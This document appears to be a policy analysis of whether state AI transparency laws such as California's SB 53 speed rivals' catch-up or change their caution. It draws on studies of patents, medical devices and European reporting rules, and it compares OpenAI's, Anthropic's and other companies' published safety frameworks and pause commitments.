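How much information a law requires companies to disclose affects both sides of the trade-off. A report that contains no usable method gives competitors little to copy and does little harm to the inventor. By this reasoning, the state laws should produce small technical spillovers and discourage research only slightly. Three studies from other fields measured these effects under rules that were much stronger or covered another kind of information.

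### A programming contest with shared code

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested what happens when competitors can see one another's methods as well as their scores. They recruited 733 people through TopCoder, a programming contest website. The task, supplied by Harvard Medical School, was to write a fast and accurate program for annotating genetic sequences.

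The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of similar skill and gave them two weeks. One group could see scores and rankings throughout, but not other people's code. The second could open the full code of every submission as soon as it arrived. The third could see code only from the second week.

| Result | Code hidden | Code visible from week two | Code visible at once |
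|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a solution | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Solutions submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct technical approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score, out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Immediate sharing reduced effort but produced the best program. Participants who answered a survey reported about 10 hours of work with shared code and 14 without it. Of the 33 people in the sharing group who submitted code, 30 had opened other people's code, and on average they looked at about 34 solutions each. The advantage was concentrated among the better programs, and the median score was slightly lower with sharing, at 11 compared with 13 without it.

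Participants in the sharing group also converged on a smaller number of promising approaches. That worked well here, but on another problem everyone might have settled on a mediocre approach and missed a better one. Boudreau and Lakhani ran each rule only once and warn against assuming that sharing generally produces better results.

The contest also reserved half of the sharing group's prize money for participants whose earlier code the winners said they had used. Developers would get no such reward under an AI disclosure law when competitors learn from their reports, so the same amount of sharing might discourage them more than it did the contestants. But the contestants shared complete, working code, while the state laws require no code. The jump from 71 to 100 is therefore weak evidence of how much a transparency report would help a rival laboratory.

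### Earlier publication of patents

A 1999 US law allowed researchers to study earlier disclosure on a much larger scale. Previously, the patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. For applications filed from 29 November 2000, the law required publication after 18 months, unless the inventor opted out and gave up foreign protection. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the rule in a letter to the Senate, warning that it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

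Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied 316,563 American applications that each had a "twin", an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office. The European office had always published applications after 18 months, so the researchers could compare each American patent with its twin to separate the effect of the new law from the importance of the invention.

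After the change, later patents cited the American patents 14.7 percent more often over ten years. The average delay before a patent received its first few citations fell by 25 to 29 percent. For example, a 40-month delay before the third citation would fall to about 29 months. Citations are an imperfect measure of learning, but these results suggest that knowledge spread faster.

The law also increased research spending. It brought disclosures forward the most for companies in fields where patents had been especially slow to issue. A company whose disclosures moved forward about 16 months more than another's (one standard deviation) increased its research spending by 4 percent. In the 2023 version, Hegde and colleagues specify that this result concerns publicly listed firms. They also estimate that the law sped up disclosure by about 1.5 years on average, compared with about two years in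 the earlier version.

Patents that were already very similar became less so after the change, while patents in distant but related areas began to overlap more. Inventors seem to have used the information to avoid duplicating one another and to borrow ideas from more distant areas. TopCoder contestants instead converged on similar approaches. One likely reason is that they were free to copy, whereas a patent lets its owner stop others from using the invention. The 1999 patent law also let inventors claim royalties for the period between publication and grant.

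AI developers have no patent-like right over the facts in a transparency report. A rival can use whatever it learns from the report, as long as it doesn't infringe a patent or break another law. The patent study shows that faster disclosure can coexist with higher research spending, but that result may depend on the legal protection that inventors kept.

### Mandatory accounts and innovation in Europe

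Companies can also lose from publishing non-technical information. In *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (2019, revised 2025), Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke studied European rules that make companies publish financial statements. Larger companies must disclose their income and describe their risks, research activities and strategy. Many smaller private companies can publish much less, but the size limits differ by country. The researchers used these differences to compare innovation in industries where the rules covered larger or smaller shares of companies, across up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018.

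Requiring another 10 percent of companies in an industry to report was associated with a 5 percent fall in the share of companies that innovated, for example from 40 percent to about 38 percent. Total spending on innovation in the industry did not fall, because some companies, probably the larger ones, spent more. The companies that had to report became less innovative on average, while other companies benefited from the reported information.

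Germany provided another test when it began to enforce its reporting rules seriously in 2007. The researchers followed more than 20,000 companies from 2002 to 2013 and again found fewer innovators where more companies had to report. This time total spending in local markets also fell, mainly in niche markets with only one or two companies. Published accounts may have shown larger competitors which niches were profitable.

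Breuer and colleagues measured innovation mostly through surveys, which counted a product as innovative if it was new to the company, even if other companies already sold it. They note that the largest companies had to report under every version of the rules, which could partly explain why innovation shifted toward them.

California's law differs in that smaller developers can read large developers' risk results but publish much less themselves. Any knowledge that spreads through the reports should therefore flow mainly from large developers to small ones. Even if a developer redacts how it achieved a result, the result may still reveal which capability is worth pursuing, a possibility raised in the European study.

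### Published results and investors

A capability result can also affect the race by helping a developer raise money for chips and staff. Investors who cannot test a model may trust a legally required report more than an advertisement, especially where the law punishes false statements. A company that is behind might also cite a rival's published result to persuade investors that the goal is achievable. Breuer and colleagues found that companies under stricter reporting rules had less difficulty getting financing, but this benefit was too small to offset how much the rules discouraged them from innovating. They studied ordinary European businesses, mostly private ones, rather than AI laboratories. A report would probably help a little-known developer most, since investors can judge the largest laboratories by their products and revenues. But the state laws do not require smaller developers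 to publish risk results, and these developers could already do so voluntarily. A report that reveals serious dangers might also frighten investors away.

### How faster catch-up could reduce caution

The spread of technical knowledge can affect how cautiously AI is developed even if it doesn't change the pace of progress at the frontier. Bostrom argues that greater openness would bring competitors closer together, because once everyone had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers would then be near the frontier, making it more likely that at least one was willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

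His main concern is a safety measure that a developer can add only after the rest of the system works. Suppose designing and testing it takes six months. A leader with a nine-month advantage can do the work and still finish first. If spillovers have reduced the advantage to five months, the leader has to choose between the safety work and its lead. A leader in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues also takes fewer precautions when the gap is small. Both points are deductions, and nobody has measured whether disclosure has narrowed the gap between AI companies.

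Bostrom considers openness about safety measures and goals plausibly beneficial, and he favors letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. He is more worried about openness about source code, scientific methods and possibly capabilities. The state laws mostly make safety measures public, but the risk results in transparency reports also reveal capabilities. His argument therefore supports publishing safety frameworks more clearly than it supports publishing those results.

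## Whether common compliance rules help later entrants

Published documents contain little about how to train a model, but they could save a later developer work on safety testing and legal compliance. The leading developers have to decide which capabilities count as dangerous, devise tests for them and write rules for acting on the results. A transparency mandate requires them to publish the rules and summaries of the results, and sets the topics that every safety framework must cover. A newcomer can copy the outline, use the same tests and plan its release with a better idea of what regulators expect. If that saves time or money, the newcomer catches up sooner, though the pace at the frontier might not change.

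However, the law creates part of the cost that a newcomer saves by copying. Suppose compliance costs a newcomer $10 million if it works everything out alone and $4 million if it can copy other companies. Copying saves $6 million, but the newcomer is still $4 million worse off than with no law, when it could release its model without any framework. The law saves it money only if it would have done the safety work anyway, perhaps because business customers insist on it. No study appears to have measured these costs for an AI company, but the companies' documents give some idea of how much they copy from one another.

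### What late publishers copied

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. More than half of the twelve companies announced theirs in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

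METR looked for nine common elements in companies' frameworks, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. Six frameworks contain all nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. The last three published later than the others. Some of the wording is similar too. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon, which published later, uses "Critical Capability Thresholds". Amazon's thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research, which Anthropic and Google also cover.

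This looks like copying, but it may also reflect the promise all the companies had made in Seoul, which included setting thresholds. Other late publishers took different approaches. xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores. NVIDIA sorts risks by a model's capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. Neither NVIDIA's framework nor Cohere's has capability thresholds of the kind METR looked for.

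The twelve frameworks are weak evidence that common rules help new companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA published theirs late, but they are among the richest companies in the world and could easily have paid for the work themselves. All twelve also existed before SB 53 took effect, so companies could copy one another without the law.

Companies that published later seem to have copied the outline of earlier frameworks more than the demanding parts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

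The gap was widest for governance, such as audits and risk committees, where the median score was 20 percent and combining the best practices would give 75 percent. A company can copy another's risk committee without new scientific research. G42 scored 38 percent on governance, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and was the only company with a dedicated risk committee of managers. Most others probably chose not to spend the money or bind themselves so tightly. The scores measure written commitments, not how carefully the companies work.

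### Ready-made frameworks and tests

Newcomers no longer have to start from a rival's framework, because METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that anyone may copy without permission. It draws mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice, and METR also released an earlier version in French and simplified Chinese. In November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* still offered the templates, along with help for developers writing their own frameworks.

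The template also shows how a follower could reuse the leaders' test results. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think each decided, as a precaution, that their model might give dangerous help with biological weapons. Under the template, a developer assumes the same about its own model if it performs similarly on biological benchmarks. It can therefore add safeguards without first running a long trial of how much the model helps novices.

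METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, written for developers well behind the leaders, could save them even more. The developer sets cutoff scores on cheap public tests, using the leaders' results as a guide. For example, on a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, a human expert scored 79 percent and GPT-4o scored 57.4 percent. If the model stays below every cutoff and has no special training on chemical or biological data, the developer treats it as not posing a catastrophic risk and skips the more expensive tests. The developer can also sometimes argue that its model lacks a dangerous skill because it is generally less capable than a model that someone has already tested and reported on.

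METR calls these templates illustrative and does not recommend them. They also leave the hardest work to the developer. The longer template has no threshold for harmful manipulation, and METR warns that its suggested safeguards may not be enough. Before releasing a model that could help with biological weapons, the developer has to verify that thousands of hours of attempts do not produce a general way around the safeguards. Another company's results cannot replace that test, because the developer has to attack its own model's safeguards.

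Copying the leaders' tests is even harder. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often use private, internal tests and give little justification for their thresholds. In the frameworks it compares, OpenAI defined its "High" cyber threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind used the extra harm the model would cause. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. Its framework went through five new versions between May 2025 and November 2026, so a newcomer that copied the 2025 text would have an outdated version.

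SB 53 does little to settle these differences. In its findings, the California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the law lets each developer define its own thresholds and choose its own tests, so a newcomer knows which topics to cover but not what would count as adequate coverage.

The EU offers more guidance. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that it is unclear what this means in practice, but the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail. For each risk, for example, the developer must define measurable levels, including at least one that its model has not reached.

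AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that regulators presume a company following the Code complies with the relevant articles of the Act. This should reduce uncertainty more for a newcomer than for Anthropic or OpenAI, which already had frameworks similar to the one the Code requires. The Code also helps the leaders. Its final version appeared in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began, so every developer received the guidance at the same time. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

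### Who writes and who only reads

Smaller developers can read the leaders' documents without publishing much in return. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and they required only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write a framework. Money from investors doesn't count as revenue, so a start-up with $300 million in sales could raise $5 billion, spend $1 billion training a model, and still publish only the basic facts about that model. It would have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it could keep its risk assessments private while studying those of its larger rivals.

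The legislators wrote in their findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law.

Foreign developers are in a similar position, though for different reasons. SB 53's definitions do not mention where a developer is based, so on paper a Chinese company above both thresholds has the same duties as an American one. But an efficient model may fall below the compute threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is about one twenty-eighth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's threshold for its strictest duties.

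The rules are also hard to enforce against some foreign developers. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but would struggle to collect them from a company with no offices or assets in the United States. The state has more power over companies that want to sell to Californian businesses, and the EU's Act likewise covers foreign companies that supply models in the European market. A developer that serves only Chinese customers has little reason to follow either law.

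The published frameworks show the same imbalance. A November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six organizations that had promised in Seoul or later to publish a framework but had not yet done so. Three were Chinese: Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. The others were Mistral in France, Inflection in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Both lists predate SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, so they don't show that anyone has ignored the law. They do show that some developers could read other companies' frameworks for more than a year without publishing their own.

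### How followers fare in medical devices and drugs

The best evidence that published rules help followers comes from medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration must approve a high-risk device before a company can sell it. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company in a new device category spent 34 percent longer, or 7.2 months, in the approval process than a follower. The data covered approvals from 1977 to 2007, according to a 2014 abstract by Stern.

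New technology does not seem to explain the delay. The FDA first approved implantable defibrillators in 1983, and in 1998 it began putting some modified versions in new categories. The first devices in those categories still took longer, even though the agency had years of experience with the technology, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*.

Formal guidance on how the FDA would evaluate an application helped later entrants. MedWrench's *Two Eminent Reasons to Speed Device Approvals* (2015) gives the example of drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug. The FDA received the first application in 2002 but didn't publish guidance until 2008, after five of these stents had completed or entered review. Across the devices in the study, guidance cut later companies' approval times by about 6.1 months, or 41 percent. FDAnews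 reports reductions ranging from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents.

Small companies made up only 6.9 to 17.2 percent of first entrants in device markets, depending on the definition of small. Stern reported in the 2014 abstract that financially constrained companies' share was 25 to 52 percent lower among first entrants than among followers. Unclear rules may therefore have discouraged small companies from trying something new, and clearer rules helped those that came later.

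Later entrants do not always have the advantage. Earlier studies that Stern cites found that the first drug of its kind tends to move through approval faster than later ones. According to FDAnews, Stern's explanation is that drugs resemble one another more than devices do and that the FDA has regulated drugs for much longer. The rules for AI models are new and the companies' tests still differ, so AI looks more like devices in these respects.

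Generic drugs are a special case, because the law lets followers use the first company's evidence. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company can sell a generic drug in the United States without repeating the original clinical trials. It generally has to show that its product contains the same active ingredient and that the body absorbs it in the same way. In return, the original company can get a longer patent and a period, usually five years for a new active ingredient, in which the FDA accepts no generic applications that rely on its data. The AI disclosure laws give leaders no comparable protection.

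A generic drug company can rely on someone else's trials because it sells the same drug, but two AI models with equal benchmark scores may behave very differently when someone tries to misuse them. The METR template comes closest to the rule for generic drugs when it lets a developer cite a more capable model that has already passed its tests. But that argument can only show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, not that its safeguards work.

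| | High-risk medical devices | Generic drugs | State AI disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company need approval before sale? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What can a follower reuse? | Guidance on what to submit | The original company's clinical trials | Frameworks and summaries of risk results |
| What must it still do? | Show that its own device is safe and effective | Show that its drug is equivalent | Follow its own framework, if it is large enough to need one |

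The most important difference is that medical devices need approval before they can be sold. A device company cannot earn anything from sales while it waits for the FDA, so guidance that shortens the wait brings its revenue forward. The state AI laws let a developer release its model on the day it publishes its report, so there is no official wait to shorten and no direct equivalent of the 6.1 months that device companies saved. Common rules can only reduce the time an AI developer spends on its own preparation.

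### Whether compliance costs protect large companies

Some people expect disclosure laws to hold newcomers back. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53's critics called its requirements unduly burdensome and feared they might inhibit innovation. Writing a framework costs about the same whether a company has many customers or few. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but only 0.05 percent for one with $20 billion.

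Evidence from medical devices supports this concern. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that when the FDA loosened its rules for some types of device, more companies entered the market, and the quantity and quality of new technology rose, especially among smaller and less experienced firms. Severe adverse events did not increase. These results are compatible with Stern's, since clear rules are easier for newcomers than unclear ones, but looser rules may be easier still.

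Rogers studied rules that a company had to satisfy before it could sell a device, which are much more demanding than a duty to publish documents. California also exempts the companies that would find the fixed cost hardest to bear. The burden is therefore most likely to matter for a company just above $500 million in revenue. Templates reduce its costs, but it still has to produce the same documents as the largest developers, and from 2028 it will also have to pay for an annual audit in Illinois.

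### How the saving compares with the cost of training

Training a model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations costs far more than documenting it. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach that threshold. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to about $139 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. New York's original bill set a similar threshold, covering developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute.

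The $10 million compliance bill could consist of $6 million for 15 employees at $400,000 a year each, $600,000 for 3,000 hours of attacks on the safeguards at $200 an hour, and $3.4 million for other tests and legal advice. These figures are assumptions chosen to favor the theory that common rules help newcomers. If copying saved $6 million, that would be about 4 percent of the cost of the training run, or 0.4 percent for a run that cost ten times as much.

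The developer could spend the $6 million on more computing power. If compute needs halve every eight months, as Epoch AI estimates, 4 percent more compute equals about two weeks of progress in training methods. For the larger run, the saving would equal less than two days of progress.

Device companies had more at stake. Stern estimated that the extra wait cost the first company in a category about $6.7 million, or 7 percent of the $94 million it took to bring a typical high-risk device to market.

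Saving time could matter more to an AI developer than saving money. If ready-made tests cut safety work from two months to one, a company nine months behind the leader could release its model a month earlier, which would close a ninth of the gap. But a follower that would otherwise have done no testing might release its model later because of the law, even with the best templates.

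## How published safety practices become the level rivals match

A company that already trains frontier models may care more about what the published documents show about its rivals' safety practices than about saving a few million dollars on compliance, which makes little difference to it. The state laws require large developers to publish much more about their safety practices than about their capabilities, so each company can see roughly how careful the others promise to be. A company that finds it is more careful than its rivals may decide it can relax, while one that finds it is less careful may improve to avoid embarrassment.

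The same safety scores can encourage high-scoring companies to do less and low-scoring companies to do more. In the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's score could fall by nearly half and still match the median. A company below the median could use the comparison to see which commitments it lacks.

Some developers have written rules into their own policies for how to respond to a rival's conduct.

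### OpenAI's rule on less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another company has developed or released a model at either level without comparable safeguards, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support that claim.

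Suppose OpenAI requires three equally strong safeguards against biological misuse, and a rival releases a similar model with one. OpenAI could drop to two, but not to one. If a third company had the same rule, it could not drop below two either, so the companies would not keep undercutting each other. But the least careful developer would still determine how far the others could drop.

The argument for such a rule is that a safeguard achieves little if a malicious user can get the same help elsewhere. But several companies can each use this argument to justify a small extra risk, and those risks add up. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the rule when OpenAI published it.

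Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of those companies' safeguards when it assesses whether a model's own safeguards are sufficient. A rival's transparency report could therefore influence a release even if OpenAI never used the special rule.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the April 2025 version to explain OpenAI's decisions.

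Google DeepMind set a looser condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, warning that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Published frameworks are direct evidence of what other developers have adopted, at least on paper.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if its rivals do not.

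In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic explains the change by arguing that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

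This is the clearest case of a company weakening a safety commitment because of competition, but it is poor evidence that disclosure was responsible. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it was anticipating that rivals would be less careful rather than responding to a published report that they were. The old promise was also less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the change, notes that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

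The current policy has three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed those competitors' precautions. It will delay its own work until it can.
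- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The first two apply only to models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That figure is close to the threshold, but it may not measure the same thing.

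Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. But outsiders now find it harder to tell when the company has to pause. They need to know how far behind its competitors are and what Anthropic believes about them, in addition to the information about Anthropic's models and safeguards that they needed under the old policy.

### Whether the laws supply the information

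The table compares what each rule requires a company to know with what the state laws make public. The comparison is a deduction from the texts.

| Rule | What the company needs to know | What the laws reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI may lower safeguards | A rival's model is dangerous and lacks comparable safeguards | Large developers' frameworks and summaries of risk results | Redacted details, and most practices of smaller developers |
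| Anthropic must pause when ahead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Very little | Internal models, training compute and research progress |
| Anthropic must match careful rivals | Every relevant competitor can show that its risks are contained | Written safety practices and, from 2028, audit summaries in Illinois | Most of the underlying evidence |
| Anthropic tries to match a better safeguard | The safeguard works and is affordable | Perhaps a description | The cost and some technical details |

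The laws supply more information for OpenAI's rule than for the others, but a summary still may not be enough to "rigorously confirm" anything, especially since each developer chooses its own tests. The rivals with the weakest safeguards may be small or foreign companies that publish no framework.

OpenAI can reduce its safeguards only if it confirms that a rival is careless, while Anthropic's duty to pause applies only if it confirms that it is well ahead. More disclosure about rivals could therefore allow OpenAI to reduce its safeguards, but it could also require Anthropic to pause.

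Anthropic reveals more about its internal models than the laws require. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. It promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analyzed publicly. A rival with a similar pause rule could use these reports to judge its own lead, while Anthropic might get nothing comparable in return.

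### A rival six months behind, or one

Suppose a leading company with a rule like Anthropic's finishes a highly capable model on 1 March but needs three more months of safety work to make a strong argument that the risks are contained. Anthropic does not define a significant lead, so assume this company considers any lead over two months significant.

If a credible report puts the nearest rival six months behind, the leader has to stop. It completes the safety work by 1 June and is still three months ahead, assuming the rival's speed has not changed. But if the report puts the rival only one month behind, the leader has no significant lead, so the rule lets it continue even though the model is just as dangerous and the leader has done just as little safety work.

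If the company starts with a four-month lead, that lead shrinks to two months by 1 May, and the rule then lets the company end its pause with a third of its safety work unfinished. In general, the required pause lasts as long as the safety work or the lead minus two months, whichever is shorter. The company needs a lead of at least five months to be sure of finishing that work.

In the formal models of the race, a leader can likewise be more careful when the gap is wide. The report also affects frontier pace here, because the most advanced company stops for three months in one case and not at all in the other.

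A false report could do harm in either direction. A rival that exaggerated its progress could persuade the leader not to pause. Rivals also have a reason to prefer secrecy, because hiding their progress could let them catch up during a pause. The leader, in turn, is biased toward believing that a rival is close, because that belief frees it from a burdensome obligation to pause.

### How companies explained their decisions in 2026

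If OpenAI used its rule to lower its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge this publicly. Anthropic must explain in its risk report how it compares with competitors if it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly because they pose similar risks. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report, but Anthropic may redact sensitive parts of the public version.

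The major pauses of 2026 do not seem to have been based on these rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI also said the pause had hurt its competitive position. Its rule on careless rivals, if it applied at all, would have weighed against pausing.

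Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 30 November 2026). It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had acted "proactively", according to The Straits Times. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, but recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may have chosen the shorter wait because its rivals had not agreed to wait, but this is a guess.

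### How comparison can raise standards

The laws give readers some facts that are easy to compare, such as the extent to which outside evaluators took part in a large developer's risk assessments. If one company lists three outside groups and another lists none, customers, journalists and job applicants can see the difference without technical expertise. The company with none could hire evaluators before its next release, or explain why it doesn't need them.

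The penalties for false statements may not deter a large company, since California's maximum per violation is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that has to publish a framework.

Companies also keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy may carry less legal weight.

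The most direct recent case of a company matching a rival's stronger safety practice began with a voluntary announcement. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). The cause is unusually clear because Altman identified what he was matching, but a pledge is weaker evidence than a change in practice. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

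In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also acknowledged that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. This shows that published policies influenced OpenAI, but not that they made it more careful overall. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers.

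Timing alone is weaker evidence that one developer is responding to another. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published his proposals for legislation, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing agreed capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the proposal to an essay that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had published on 22 November, so it may not have been a response to Anthropic.

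Other improvements had different or unknown causes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes stricter training, testing and monitoring since the Hugging Face attack in July, so the company's own accident is the most likely cause. In February, Anthropic set a public goal of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty program. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. The public deadline may have helped, but nobody knows how fast the work would have gone without it.

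Amodei believes competition for staff is a strong force for improvement. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He has an interest in this account, and he does not name the companies or the practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that applicants may praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about its importance. He also objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead on both capability and safety encourages others to race on both.

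Companies are more likely to copy cheap safeguards than expensive ones. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring, which aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed. On the same chips, that would lengthen a 90-day training run to about 108 days, so a rival that read about the monitoring but didn't copy it could finish about 18 days sooner. Anthropic has promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguards only if they would cost it about the same as the competitor or less. OpenAI argues that common standards would let companies take more precautions without falling behind those that take fewer.

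## How observing rivals can make a joint slowdown possible

A company that adjusts its safeguards to what its rivals do might also adjust its speed. It may keep training more powerful models because it fears falling behind, yet be willing to stop if it could see its rivals stopping too. In 2026, leaders of major AI developers said publicly that they would like to slow down together, and two economists used a model to work out what each company would have to see for that to happen. They deduced their results from the model's assumptions, not from evidence about AI companies.

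### What company leaders have said

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he answered, as quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). On another panel, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society. Amodei said he would prefer that too, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

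According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei also said that Anthropic did not slow down because of "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he argued, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out. A disclosure law in California or New York can therefore do little about the obstacle he described.

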